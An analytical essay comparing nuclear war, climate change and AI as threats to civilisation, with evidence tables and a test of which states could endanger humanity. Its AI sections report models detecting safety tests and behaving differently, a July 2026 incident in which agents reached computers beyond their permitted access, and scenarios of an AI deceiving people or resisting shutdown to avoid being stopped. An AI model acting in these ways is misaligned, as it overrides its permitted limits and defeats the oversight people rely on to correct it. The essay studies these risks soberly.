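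Climate change shows that a danger doesn't have to be fast to belong on the list. The Wall Street Journal essay argues that slow warming will give people time to adapt their farming, but it also mentions the irreversible melting of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. People can adapt to a slow change and still be unable to undo it. A resemblance to nuclear winter is also little reason to feel reassured about AI. So AI could remain on the list even if Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are right about how it does harm.

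Their case for AI is less complete than the case for climate change, however. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it and estimate how much warming it will cause. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much distrust a society can withstand before it collapses, or of how much of its distrust comes from AI.

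## How well the evidence supports each of the three threats

Nuclear war, climate change and AI have never brought down civilisation, so the evidence about all three is indirect. Scientists can measure some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as how high smoke rises from a forest fire, and use models to estimate the others. Where there is nothing to measure, people rely on scenarios and expert opinion.

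The chance that a disaster begins and the harm it would do are separate questions. Atmospheric scientists know a good deal about the harm a nuclear war could do, but they can't predict whether a president will start one. Climate change has already begun, so the open question is how bad it will get. People disagree about both how likely an AI disaster is and how much harm it would do.

The table compares the three dangers. For AI it considers loss of control, since that could threaten all of humanity most directly.

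| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision, an accident or a false alarm | Everyday emissions, already under way | A system that people cannot correct or stop |
| Speed | Hours for the attacks, months to years for famine | Decades to centuries | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Most soot clears within about a decade, but society might not recover | Temperatures could fall again, but lost ice sheets would take millennia to regrow | Possibly none, if the system resists shutdown |
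| Historical record | Two cities bombed in 1945, and several false alarms since | Long temperature records and traces of ancient climates | Laboratory tests and small incidents |
| Quality of models | Fair for the effect of soot on climate, poor for fires and society | Good for average temperature, poor for social collapse | No tested model |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of going 81 years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 92%. The record is compatible with both rates, but a 1% annual rate implies a 63% chance of nuclear war over the next century, while a 0.1% rate implies about 10%.

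### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away, and its blast wave starts more among the wreckage. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that the height the soot reaches is crucial. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, where there is little vertical mixing.

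Soot from a nuclear war spreads around the world in the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. The land cools and rainfall changes, so crops ripen too late or die in the cold. Harvests can therefore fail in countries that nobody attacked.

In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University in the United States estimated how many people would starve. The researchers put six different amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, into models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range:

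| Countries at war | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People left without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States and its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, calories from the world's main crops would fall by about 90% within three to four years. The famine would kill many times more people than the explosions, and most of the dead could be in countries that took no part in the fighting.

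The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people behave. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough food for everyone even in the scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot. That scenario involves 500 weapons, while India and Pakistan together probably have fewer than 400.

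Even the worst scenario does not lead to extinction. Based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, about 6.7 billion, roughly a billion people would still be alive after two years. Australia's wheat harvest would hold up fairly well, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both could expect many refugees. The models don't show whether the survivors could keep a modern civilisation going, but the loss of four-fifths of humanity would plausibly meet the lower end of Sears's definition.

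These estimates assume that large amounts of soot would reach the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about whether that would happen. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. They found that very little soot would rise high enough to have a lasting effect on the climate. Critics at universities replied that the simulated fires burned in a suburb with far less fuel than a crowded South Asian city. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling if the cities contained enough fuel, but the cooling lasted about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier models.

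Wildfires provide a partial test of the nuclear winter models. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months, as the models predict. However, each of those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest of the nuclear scenarios. They also burned trees, and the plastic, asphalt and furniture in a burning city may produce a different kind of smoke.

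Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists' positions on nuclear winter have tended to divide by employer since the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies usually find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories emphasise the uncertainty. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in emphasising it, because a first strike makes little sense if the attacker then starves. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions. But he accepts that the civilian scientists were not politically neutral either, and knowing who funds a researcher doesn't show how much soot a burning street produces.

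The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the subject. Their committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how many people would die. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. The largest is less than half the size of the largest war in the Rutgers study. The committee criticised some earlier work for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal. It thought a country would more likely fire about half.

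The committee found the greatest uncertainty near the start of the causal chain, about what would burn and what smoke it would produce, and near the end, about how people would react to the shortages. Uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. For example, if the amount of soot could be three times the central estimate or a third of it, even an excellent crop model will give a wide range of harvests. The committee recommended that different research groups run the same scenarios through their models, as climate scientists have done for years. It did not consider radioactive fallout, which could harm countries outside the war even if little soot rose.

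Scientists have good reason to think that nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine, since they broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. The evidence for any particular death toll is much weaker. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study of the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

### Warming beyond the expected range

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much warming governments' policies would cause. In its latest report, published in October 2026, it estimates 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, with further warming after that, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries carried out their climate pledges and kept up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

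The Straits Times' *UN sees higher global warming, even in best-case scenario* describes the first two figures as higher than the year before. But UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had already given 2.8°C for current policies, down from 3.1°C in 2024, so any increase was too small to change the rounded figure. The estimate for countries' pledges clearly rose from the earlier range of 2.3–2.5°C, partly because the United States had left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries make these pledges.

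The evidence for these projections is much better than the evidence for nuclear winter. Scientists can compare old forecasts with what happened, measure greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and track emissions from year to year. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. In 2025 they were about the same as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

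Evidence that the climate is warming does not by itself show that warming could end civilisation. UNEP warns that every extra fraction of a degree increases the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral reefs. Such damage would be terrible for many people, but showing that it could lead to global collapse would also require explaining how states, markets and food supplies would fail, which climate models do not cover.

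The projection of 2.8°C is also a central estimate, and actual warming could be higher. Interia GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news report, gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. Part of the uncertainty comes from how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with 90% confidence that the figure is between 2°C and 5°C.

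Unlikely outcomes can account for much of the total risk. Suppose that 3°C of warming did one unit of harm and 5°C did a hundred, because it caused several large countries to collapse. A 2% chance of 5°C would then add twice as much to the expected harm as the far more likely 3°C. These numbers are invented, and finding real ones would require research on how societies behave in extreme heat.

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame", a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that scientists had neglected research on extreme climate outcomes. They gave several reasons. The Paris Agreement had directed attention to 1.5°C and 2°C, so researchers wrote too little about warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. Climate scientists also tend to avoid dramatic claims, especially in reports that many people must agree on. Extreme outcomes are also hard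 to study because one crisis can lead to another. For example, a drought might cause a financial crisis, which might weaken a government that was already fighting a war.

The article describes one way heat and politics could combine. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. If emissions and population both grew quickly, about two billion people could live in such places by 2070. Some of the affected countries are politically fragile, and some have nuclear weapons. Kemp and colleagues called for research on how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might reinforce each other, and on the point at which societies would break down.

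Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They pointed out that many studies of climate damage already used scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both sides can be partly right, since a study can assume extreme emissions but cover only crop yields or sea levels, leaving out the effects on governments. Kemp and colleagues showed a gap in the research, but they did not show that collapse is likely, and further research could lower estimates of the risk as well as raise them.

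Experts on nuclear winter received nearly the opposite advice. The National Academies committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The difference makes sense because nuclear winter research began with the largest wars and has paid less attention to smaller ones, while climate research has concentrated on the levels to which governments hope to limit warming.

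### What AI tests and incidents can show

Researchers studying the threat from AI have to work from scenarios, experiments on current systems and a few incidents. They have no record of AI disasters comparable to the century of temperature measurements used to study climate change, and no tested theory comparable to atmospheric physics.

The most careful scenario study so far is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They chose three dangers that humans already understand: nuclear war, engineered diseases and geoengineering, here meaning a deliberate attempt to make the climate unliveable. They drew on existing research to judge whether an AI could use each one to cause human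 extinction.

Humans would be hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction, and pandemics a bigger threat. In the geoengineering scenario, unlike ordinary climate change, the AI would have to get factories to make huge quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does.

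Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of physical systems such as weapons or factories, deceived or persuaded people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and kept working without human help after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable, a technology news site, also stresses that people would have to give the AI access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction in every scenario, but they thought causing it would be immensely difficult and would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

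This conclusion is only about extinction. If AI caused the Rutgers team's worst nuclear war, most of humanity would die, which would not meet RAND's test for extinction but would count as an existential threat under Sears's definition. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible to him than AI doom. The comparison is slightly odd because his study treats both as ways AI might cause harm.

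A more basic objection appears in the discussion of *yes rand ai could really cause human extinction*, a reply posted on the LessWrong forum. If humans had already lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to eliminate the survivors and order some people to help. The time RAND expected people to have would then be of little use. This shows that loss of control is the decisive step, but not how an AI would take control. RAND's study is more convincing on the difficulty of killing everyone than on the difficulty of taking power first.

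The *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals more directly with loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. They concluded that current AI systems lacked the abilities this would require, but were improving at some of them, such as working for longer without supervision. They also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

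According to that report, AI models have become better at detecting when someone is testing them, and may behave differently when they do. This weakens the evidence from safety tests in general, because a reassuring result could mean either that a model is safe or that it detected the test. Climate research has no equivalent problem, because temperatures don't change in response to scientists measuring them.

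Researchers have tested one of RAND's routes, disease, by measuring whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent several weeks on harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Only four people in the first group (about 5.2%) and five in the second (about 6.6%) completed the central set of tasks.

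The trial found no clear benefit from AI on this main measure, but the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis by the same researchers suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with a small drop or with more than a doubling. Much stronger models have appeared since the trial ended in August 2025. The participants were also beginners, so governments can learn little from the trial about what AI could do for a trained biologist or a state weapons programme.

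The trial is still valuable because it tested a claim that people had mostly argued about using results from written exams. Language models can answer difficult biology questions, but growing cells takes skills that are hard to pick up from text.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 differs from earlier evidence because nobody planned it as an experiment. Until then, researchers had seen AI agents break their restrictions mostly in artificial settings, and a sceptic could say that it would never happen elsewhere.

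The incident meets RAND's four requirements only in part. The agents gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach, and acted together for a time before humans stopped them. But they did not control weapons or factories, they ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off, and there is no sign that harming humanity was their goal. The incident makes a serious AI accident more believable and makes it harder to assume that developers will always notice trouble in time. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could keep control of anything once people were trying to take it back.

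The number of AI incidents is also a limited measure of danger. If minor accidents become more frequent, AI may be getting more dangerous, or companies may be running more agents and reporting more of what goes wrong. Aviation safety experts can learn from near misses because they know how crashes happen, but nobody knows which small AI failures lead to a loss of control.

### Why experts' estimates are hard to rank

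Experts disagree widely about which danger is greatest. During Donald Trump's first term as US president, Matt McDonald, an international relations scholar at the University of Queensland, asked 79 colleagues what they considered the key threats to global security. He received 59 replies from 11 countries. Respondents named climate change three times as often as the next threat, poverty and inequality, which was followed by nationalism and Trump himself. In his summary of the results, McDonald doesn't mention AI, and he mentions nuclear weapons only in a remark about Trump picking fights with other powers.

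Toby Ord ranked the threats very differently in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, and at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

McDonald's colleagues and Ord were answering different questions. The colleagues were considering threats to global security, which can include things that are already hurting people, and this is why poverty ranked so high in the survey. Ord counted only extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's future, so a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered. McDonald describes his survey as informal, and he chose whom to ask. Ord's numbers are his own judgement, and he warned that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

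In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to get estimates from a larger group. From June to October, 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. For each danger, the table gives the median forecast of the superforecasters and of the experts who specialised in that danger:

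| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The lower extinction risk they gave nuclear weapons is consistent with the Rutgers team's finding that even a huge nuclear war would leave many people alive.

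Nuclear experts estimated the nuclear risk and AI experts the AI risk, so the column for specialists is not one group's ranking. People who spend their careers on a danger may also have chosen it because they were already worried. About four in ten of all the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to AI risk. The tournament included no comparable estimate for climate change, so its results can't settle the disagreement between Ord and McDonald's colleagues.

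Discussion didn't bring the forecasters much closer together. The institute later ran a separate two-month project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%. They disagreed mainly about how the world works in general, including how quickly powerful technologies change it, and expected to keep disagreeing for many years.

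In another study, published in 2024, the institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters how likely it was that a disaster would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. Ten million deaths would be fewer than in the smallest war the Rutgers team modelled and far short of extinction, so comparing that 5% with the 3% for extinction by AI doesn't show that the two dangers are about the same size.

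Surveys of AI researchers have similar problems. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was about 14%. The question set no deadline, and it also covered futures in which everyone survives but machines are in control. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting politics or war.

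Some of the estimates also overlap. If an AI system misreads a radar signal and a nuclear war follows, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons. If a drought contributed to the same war, the deaths could also be counted under climate change. Adding up the estimates for the three threats could therefore count one disaster several times.

A few of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, so their low figure for extinction deserves less trust than their earlier record would suggest. But the institute found no relationship between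 forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and their concern about extinction, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about extinction.

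## What would make a state capable of endangering humanity

Most forecasts of catastrophe don't say which government, if any, would cause it. In a 2021 paper, "Great Powers, Polarity, and Existential Threats to Humanity", Sears asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity, and proposed calling those states the great powers. Scholars usually use the term for states of the first rank, judged by how well they could compete with other states.

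Sears assessed the capacity of China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change and AI. According to the paper's abstract, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)* reproduces, only China, Russia and the United States qualified. Neither the abstract nor Belfield's summary in *Nathan Sears* gives the number of warheads, tonnes of carbon or computer chips required, so anyone who applies the test with numbers is choosing their own thresholds rather than using Sears's. One danger seems to be enough to qualify a state. Russia emits far less carbon dioxide than China or the United States and has no leading AI company, so it probably qualified on its nuclear weapons alone.

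Belfield instead asks who is "contributing to existential risk", which is an easier criterion to meet than being capable of endangering humanity. A farmer who takes a tenth of a reservoir's water contributes to a shortage, but could not have emptied the reservoir alone. The two criteria give different answers for climate change in particular.

### Rivals' measures of rank

The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) developed one of the most careful of the usual measures of great-power status. She started with the states that historians and political scientists agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. For each decade, she compared their economies and armed forces with those of the leading state (Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States after that). She took the middle half of the results as the normal range for a great power, and the bottom of that range as the threshold.

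| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Normal range for great powers | Median | China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

China's GDP is larger than America's in this table because Lind adjusted for lower Chinese prices. She also tested GDP per person on its own, but it did not separate great powers from other countries. Many small countries are rich, and the Soviet Union never got above 37% of the leading state's level.

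Only the United States and China meet all of Lind's thresholds today. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but spend too little on their armed forces. India and Russia are close to the economic thresholds but far below the military spending threshold. More recent figures for India are consistent with this. India spent $92.1 billion on its military in 2025, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), or about 10% of the American total of $954 billion.

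Lind leaves nuclear weapons out of her measures. She thinks they strengthen a country's defences but cannot make it a great power. Russia therefore fails her test, although it passes Sears's because it has about as many warheads as the United States.

*Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* recognises only one great power, because only the United States can send powerful forces anywhere in the world. John Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, names the same three great powers as Sears. He thinks China and Russia had developed the necessary economic and military strength by about 2017. In replies to the article, Goddard, MacDonald and Nexon accuse him of "military myopia", and another critic disputes his claim that the world now has more than two great powers. His agreement with Sears is partly a coincidence, since he is looking for states that could put up a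 serious fight against the United States, whereas Sears is looking for those that could end civilisation.

Sears's measure of great-power status is absolute, while the usual measures are relative. Lind's ranking, for example, would stay the same if every state cut its armed forces by 90%. Under Sears's test, deep enough cuts in nuclear weapons, emissions and dangerous AI would leave the world with no great powers, and there could be dozens of them if the means of destruction became cheap.

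Sears's choice of eight states fits awkwardly with his definition of a great power. The eight are leading states by ordinary standards, and they include Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, but leave out Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which do. Pakistan's economy is smaller than Belgium's, but that definition would make it a great power if its arsenal could cause the collapse of civilisation. Sears would have had to measure the arsenal to find out whether it could.

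### How many warheads are enough

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with bombers. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that Russia and the United States have about 83% of the usable warheads. That is about 8,100 warheads, or roughly 4,000 each.

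| State | Estimated warheads in stockpile | Half of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | about 4,000 each | about 2,000 each |
| China | 620 | 310 |
| France | 290 | 145 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | about 112 |
| India | 190 | 95 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 85 |
| Israel | 90 | 45 |
| North Korea | about 60 | about 30 |

The figures for France, the United Kingdom and Israel are SIPRI's estimates for January 2025, and the others are for January 2026. The last column is based on the National Academies committee's view that a country would probably fire about half its arsenal.

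A warhead count says little about danger to humanity without an estimate of the soot the explosions would produce. In the Rutgers team's models, 100 fairly small weapons used on cities in India and Pakistan would leave 255 million people without food. With 250 more powerful weapons the figure is about 2.1 billion, and with 4,400 it is 5.3 billion. Each of these could serve as the threshold for Sears's test:

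| Weapons needed | Warheads counted | States that would pass alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Whole stockpile | United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom, India, Pakistan |
| 250 | Whole stockpile | United States, Russia, China, France |
| 250 | Half of the stockpile | United States, Russia, China |
| 4,400 | Only those deployed | None |

The number of states that qualify therefore ranges from seven at the lowest threshold to none at the highest. The lowest is hard to defend, because a famine that killed 255 million people would be among the worst disasters in history, but most countries would survive it. The highest is too strict, since it requires more warheads than all nine states had deployed. A famine affecting two billion people is a more plausible minimum for the collapse of civilisation, though nobody knows the true minimum.

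The third row matches Sears's answer, but he could not have reached it this way in 2021. SIPRI then estimated that China had about 350 warheads, half of which is 175. It estimated that France had 290, so a threshold based on the whole stockpile would have needed to fall between 290 and 350 to include China and exclude France. Sears may have counted explosive power, since some Chinese warheads are very large. Otherwise, China probably qualified through its emissions or its AI.

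China's position is now much clearer. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Even if China has more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian one. That gap matters much less under Sears's test than in a ranking of nuclear strength, because a state that can cause a worldwide famine with 250 weapons gains little more capacity to destroy humanity from its next thousand.

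These results assume that the attacker targets crowded cities and that the Rutgers team's soot estimates are right. Strikes on missile silos in sparsely populated areas would start far fewer fires. If the Los Alamos researchers are right that little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate, no state could endanger humanity through famine alone, whatever the size of its arsenal.

India and Pakistan each have fewer than 250 warheads, but they have 360 between them and would be most likely to use them against each other. Most of their weapons are less powerful than those in the 250-weapon scenario, so comparing warhead counts overstates the harm they could do. Even so, a war between two states that each fall below the threshold could do as much harm as an attack by one state that meets it. A list of individual states would miss this danger because it depends on both arsenals.

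### How much warming one state can cause

Scientists can estimate how much each country adds to total warming, although no one can say which country's emissions caused a particular drought. The world warms roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the increase at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

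China is the largest emitter. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tracks emissions, puts its output from fossil fuels and industry at about 12 billion tonnes a year, nearly a third of the world total. Suppose China kept this up for 50 years:

12 billion tonnes × 50 years = 600 billion tonnes

600 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.27°C

With the IPCC's likely range, the result is between 0.16°C and 0.38°C. The same calculation for other large emitters, using the Global Carbon Project's figures for 2023, gives these results:

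| State | Annual carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | Warming from 50 more years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 12 | 0.27°C |
| United States | 4.9 | 0.11°C |
| India | 3.1 | 0.07°C |
| Russia | 1.8 | 0.04°C |

The eight states in Sears's paper together emit about 24 billion tonnes a year, which would add about 0.5°C over the same period. All of these figures exclude methane and other greenhouse gases, and they are based on constant emissions as a simplification, not a forecast.

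On these numbers, no state passes Sears's test alone. China would have to emit at its present rate for about 370 years to warm the planet by 2°C by itself. It also could not prevent dangerous warming alone. UNEP's central estimate for current policies is 2.8°C by 2100, and removing 0.27°C from that would still leave about 2.5°C of warming.

Counting past emissions makes the United States look worse and China somewhat better. The United States has emitted roughly 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850, more than any other country. At the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, those emissions account for about 0.19°C. This is a good reason to hold the United States more responsible than others, but it does not show that the country has a capacity to destroy humanity that others lack.

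A defender of Sears could reply that small additions matter near a tipping point, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet begins an irreversible retreat. If the world were 0.1°C short of one, China's emissions over the next 50 years would be enough to cross it, but so would America's, or those of several smaller countries combined. Each could be enough only because the emissions of all the others had already brought the world that close.

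Belfield's wording suits climate change better than Sears's, because China and the United States clearly contribute to the danger even though neither could cause it alone. However, there is no reason to stop at three states under that wording, because there is no natural threshold for how large a contribution must be to count. India emits considerably more than Russia, which Sears counted as a great power.

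A state might one day be able to change the climate by itself. In an earlier essay, *Scientific Progress vs. Power Politics*, Sears (2019) mentioned solar radiation management, or cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. He thought such methods might make humans the masters of the climate system. A single government with enough high-flying aircraft could attempt this without other countries' consent, and the effects would reach even those that had refused. In the case of climate change, this would be much closer than a coal-fired power station to the kind of national capability Sears had in mind.

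### The search for a unit of AI

AI has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to warheads or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and any of several things might make a state dangerous. In the same essay, Sears wrote that gains in hardware, software and data might make superintelligence a reality, but only hardware is easy to count.

The hardware provides compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated made up 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The United States had about 75% of the compute in their data and China about 15%, which left about 10% for the other six states on Sears's list and the rest of the world combined. These figures describe early 2025, and companies have since built much larger data centres.

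Compute is easier to observe than software, but the same chips can train a model to design weapons or to recommend films, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer chips. A compute threshold that identified dangerous states this year might therefore miss some next year. It is also unclear which state the compute belongs to when an American company builds a data centre in the Gulf. The host government could seize the building but might not be able to run the systems inside.

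Some countries matter because others depend on them to make advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has built a leading AI model, but either could slow down the states that have.

The quality of a state's best models is a more direct measure. In 2024, Lind considered the United States and China the two leaders in emerging technologies, including AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones, on average, since 2023. Among the other states Sears measured, France has Mistral, whose models have generally trailed the leaders. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

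Lind's objection to GDP per person also applies to AI. An average doesn't show how advanced the leading part of an economy is. The Soviet Union, for example, built world-class nuclear weapons while most of its people lived poorly. Similarly, the number of citizens who use chatbots is a poor guide to whether a country could produce a dangerous AI system, because one very capable laboratory might be enough.

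A lead in models may not last long. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best openly released models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. This is hard to square with its estimate for China, since many of the leading open models are Chinese, but in both estimates the delay is a matter of months. If the first system able to help design a devastating disease were closed, and an open one could do the same within a year, many states and private groups would soon have that capability too. No nuclear power has lost its exclusive position so quickly. These states and groups would still need chips to run the model and a laboratory to produce the disease.

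A model's overall quality is also a poor guide to harm, since a model can be excellent at law and useless at biology. Tests of cyberattack and biological skills come closer to what Sears wanted to measure, but they leave out the abilities of the state that has the model. A government with experienced hackers could do more with a mediocre model than a government without them could with an excellent one.

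State weapons programmes can also be very dangerous without AI. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield points out that the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then cheated by launching the largest biological weapons programme ever. It was the only such programme with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Sears's three tests would have missed it, even though biological weapons were among the existential threats he worried about. If a state with a similar programme added AI today, it would be hard to tell how much of the danger came from the AI.

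AI's ability to do AI research might matter most, because a state whose systems improved themselves could quickly pull ahead of the others. This ability is also the hardest to observe from outside. A rival can photograph a data centre but can't see whether people or AI designed the latest training method. Companies' own measurements are not much better evidence, since a company may want to impress investors or reassure regulators.

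A state must also be able to use what its companies own. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies owned about 80% of the compute, up from 40% in 2019. Governments have some legal power over these companies. The American Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to put defence orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. These powers would help a government take over a model, but its officials might not know which model to take or how to operate it safely.

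None of these measures works alone. A state would need a sufficiently dangerous system, the chips to run it, and enough authority over the people who built it. For a biological attack, it would also need laboratories. The United States and China come closest to having all of these. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, and no government is known to have an AI weapon that could bring down civilisation. On present evidence, no state passes Sears's test through AI, so including AI in the test amounts to a forecast about which states might pass later.

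### Possession, intent and control

Sears's test is whether a state has the means to destroy humanity. How dangerous that state is also depends on whether its leaders would knowingly use those means, and whether they can decide what happens and stop it.

Possession of weapons is a sensible starting point because leaders and their plans can change faster than arsenals. An election can replace a cautious president in a day, while building 250 warheads takes years. Sears's approach also avoids guessing at leaders' intentions, but it doesn't distinguish a government that would never use its weapons from one that would.

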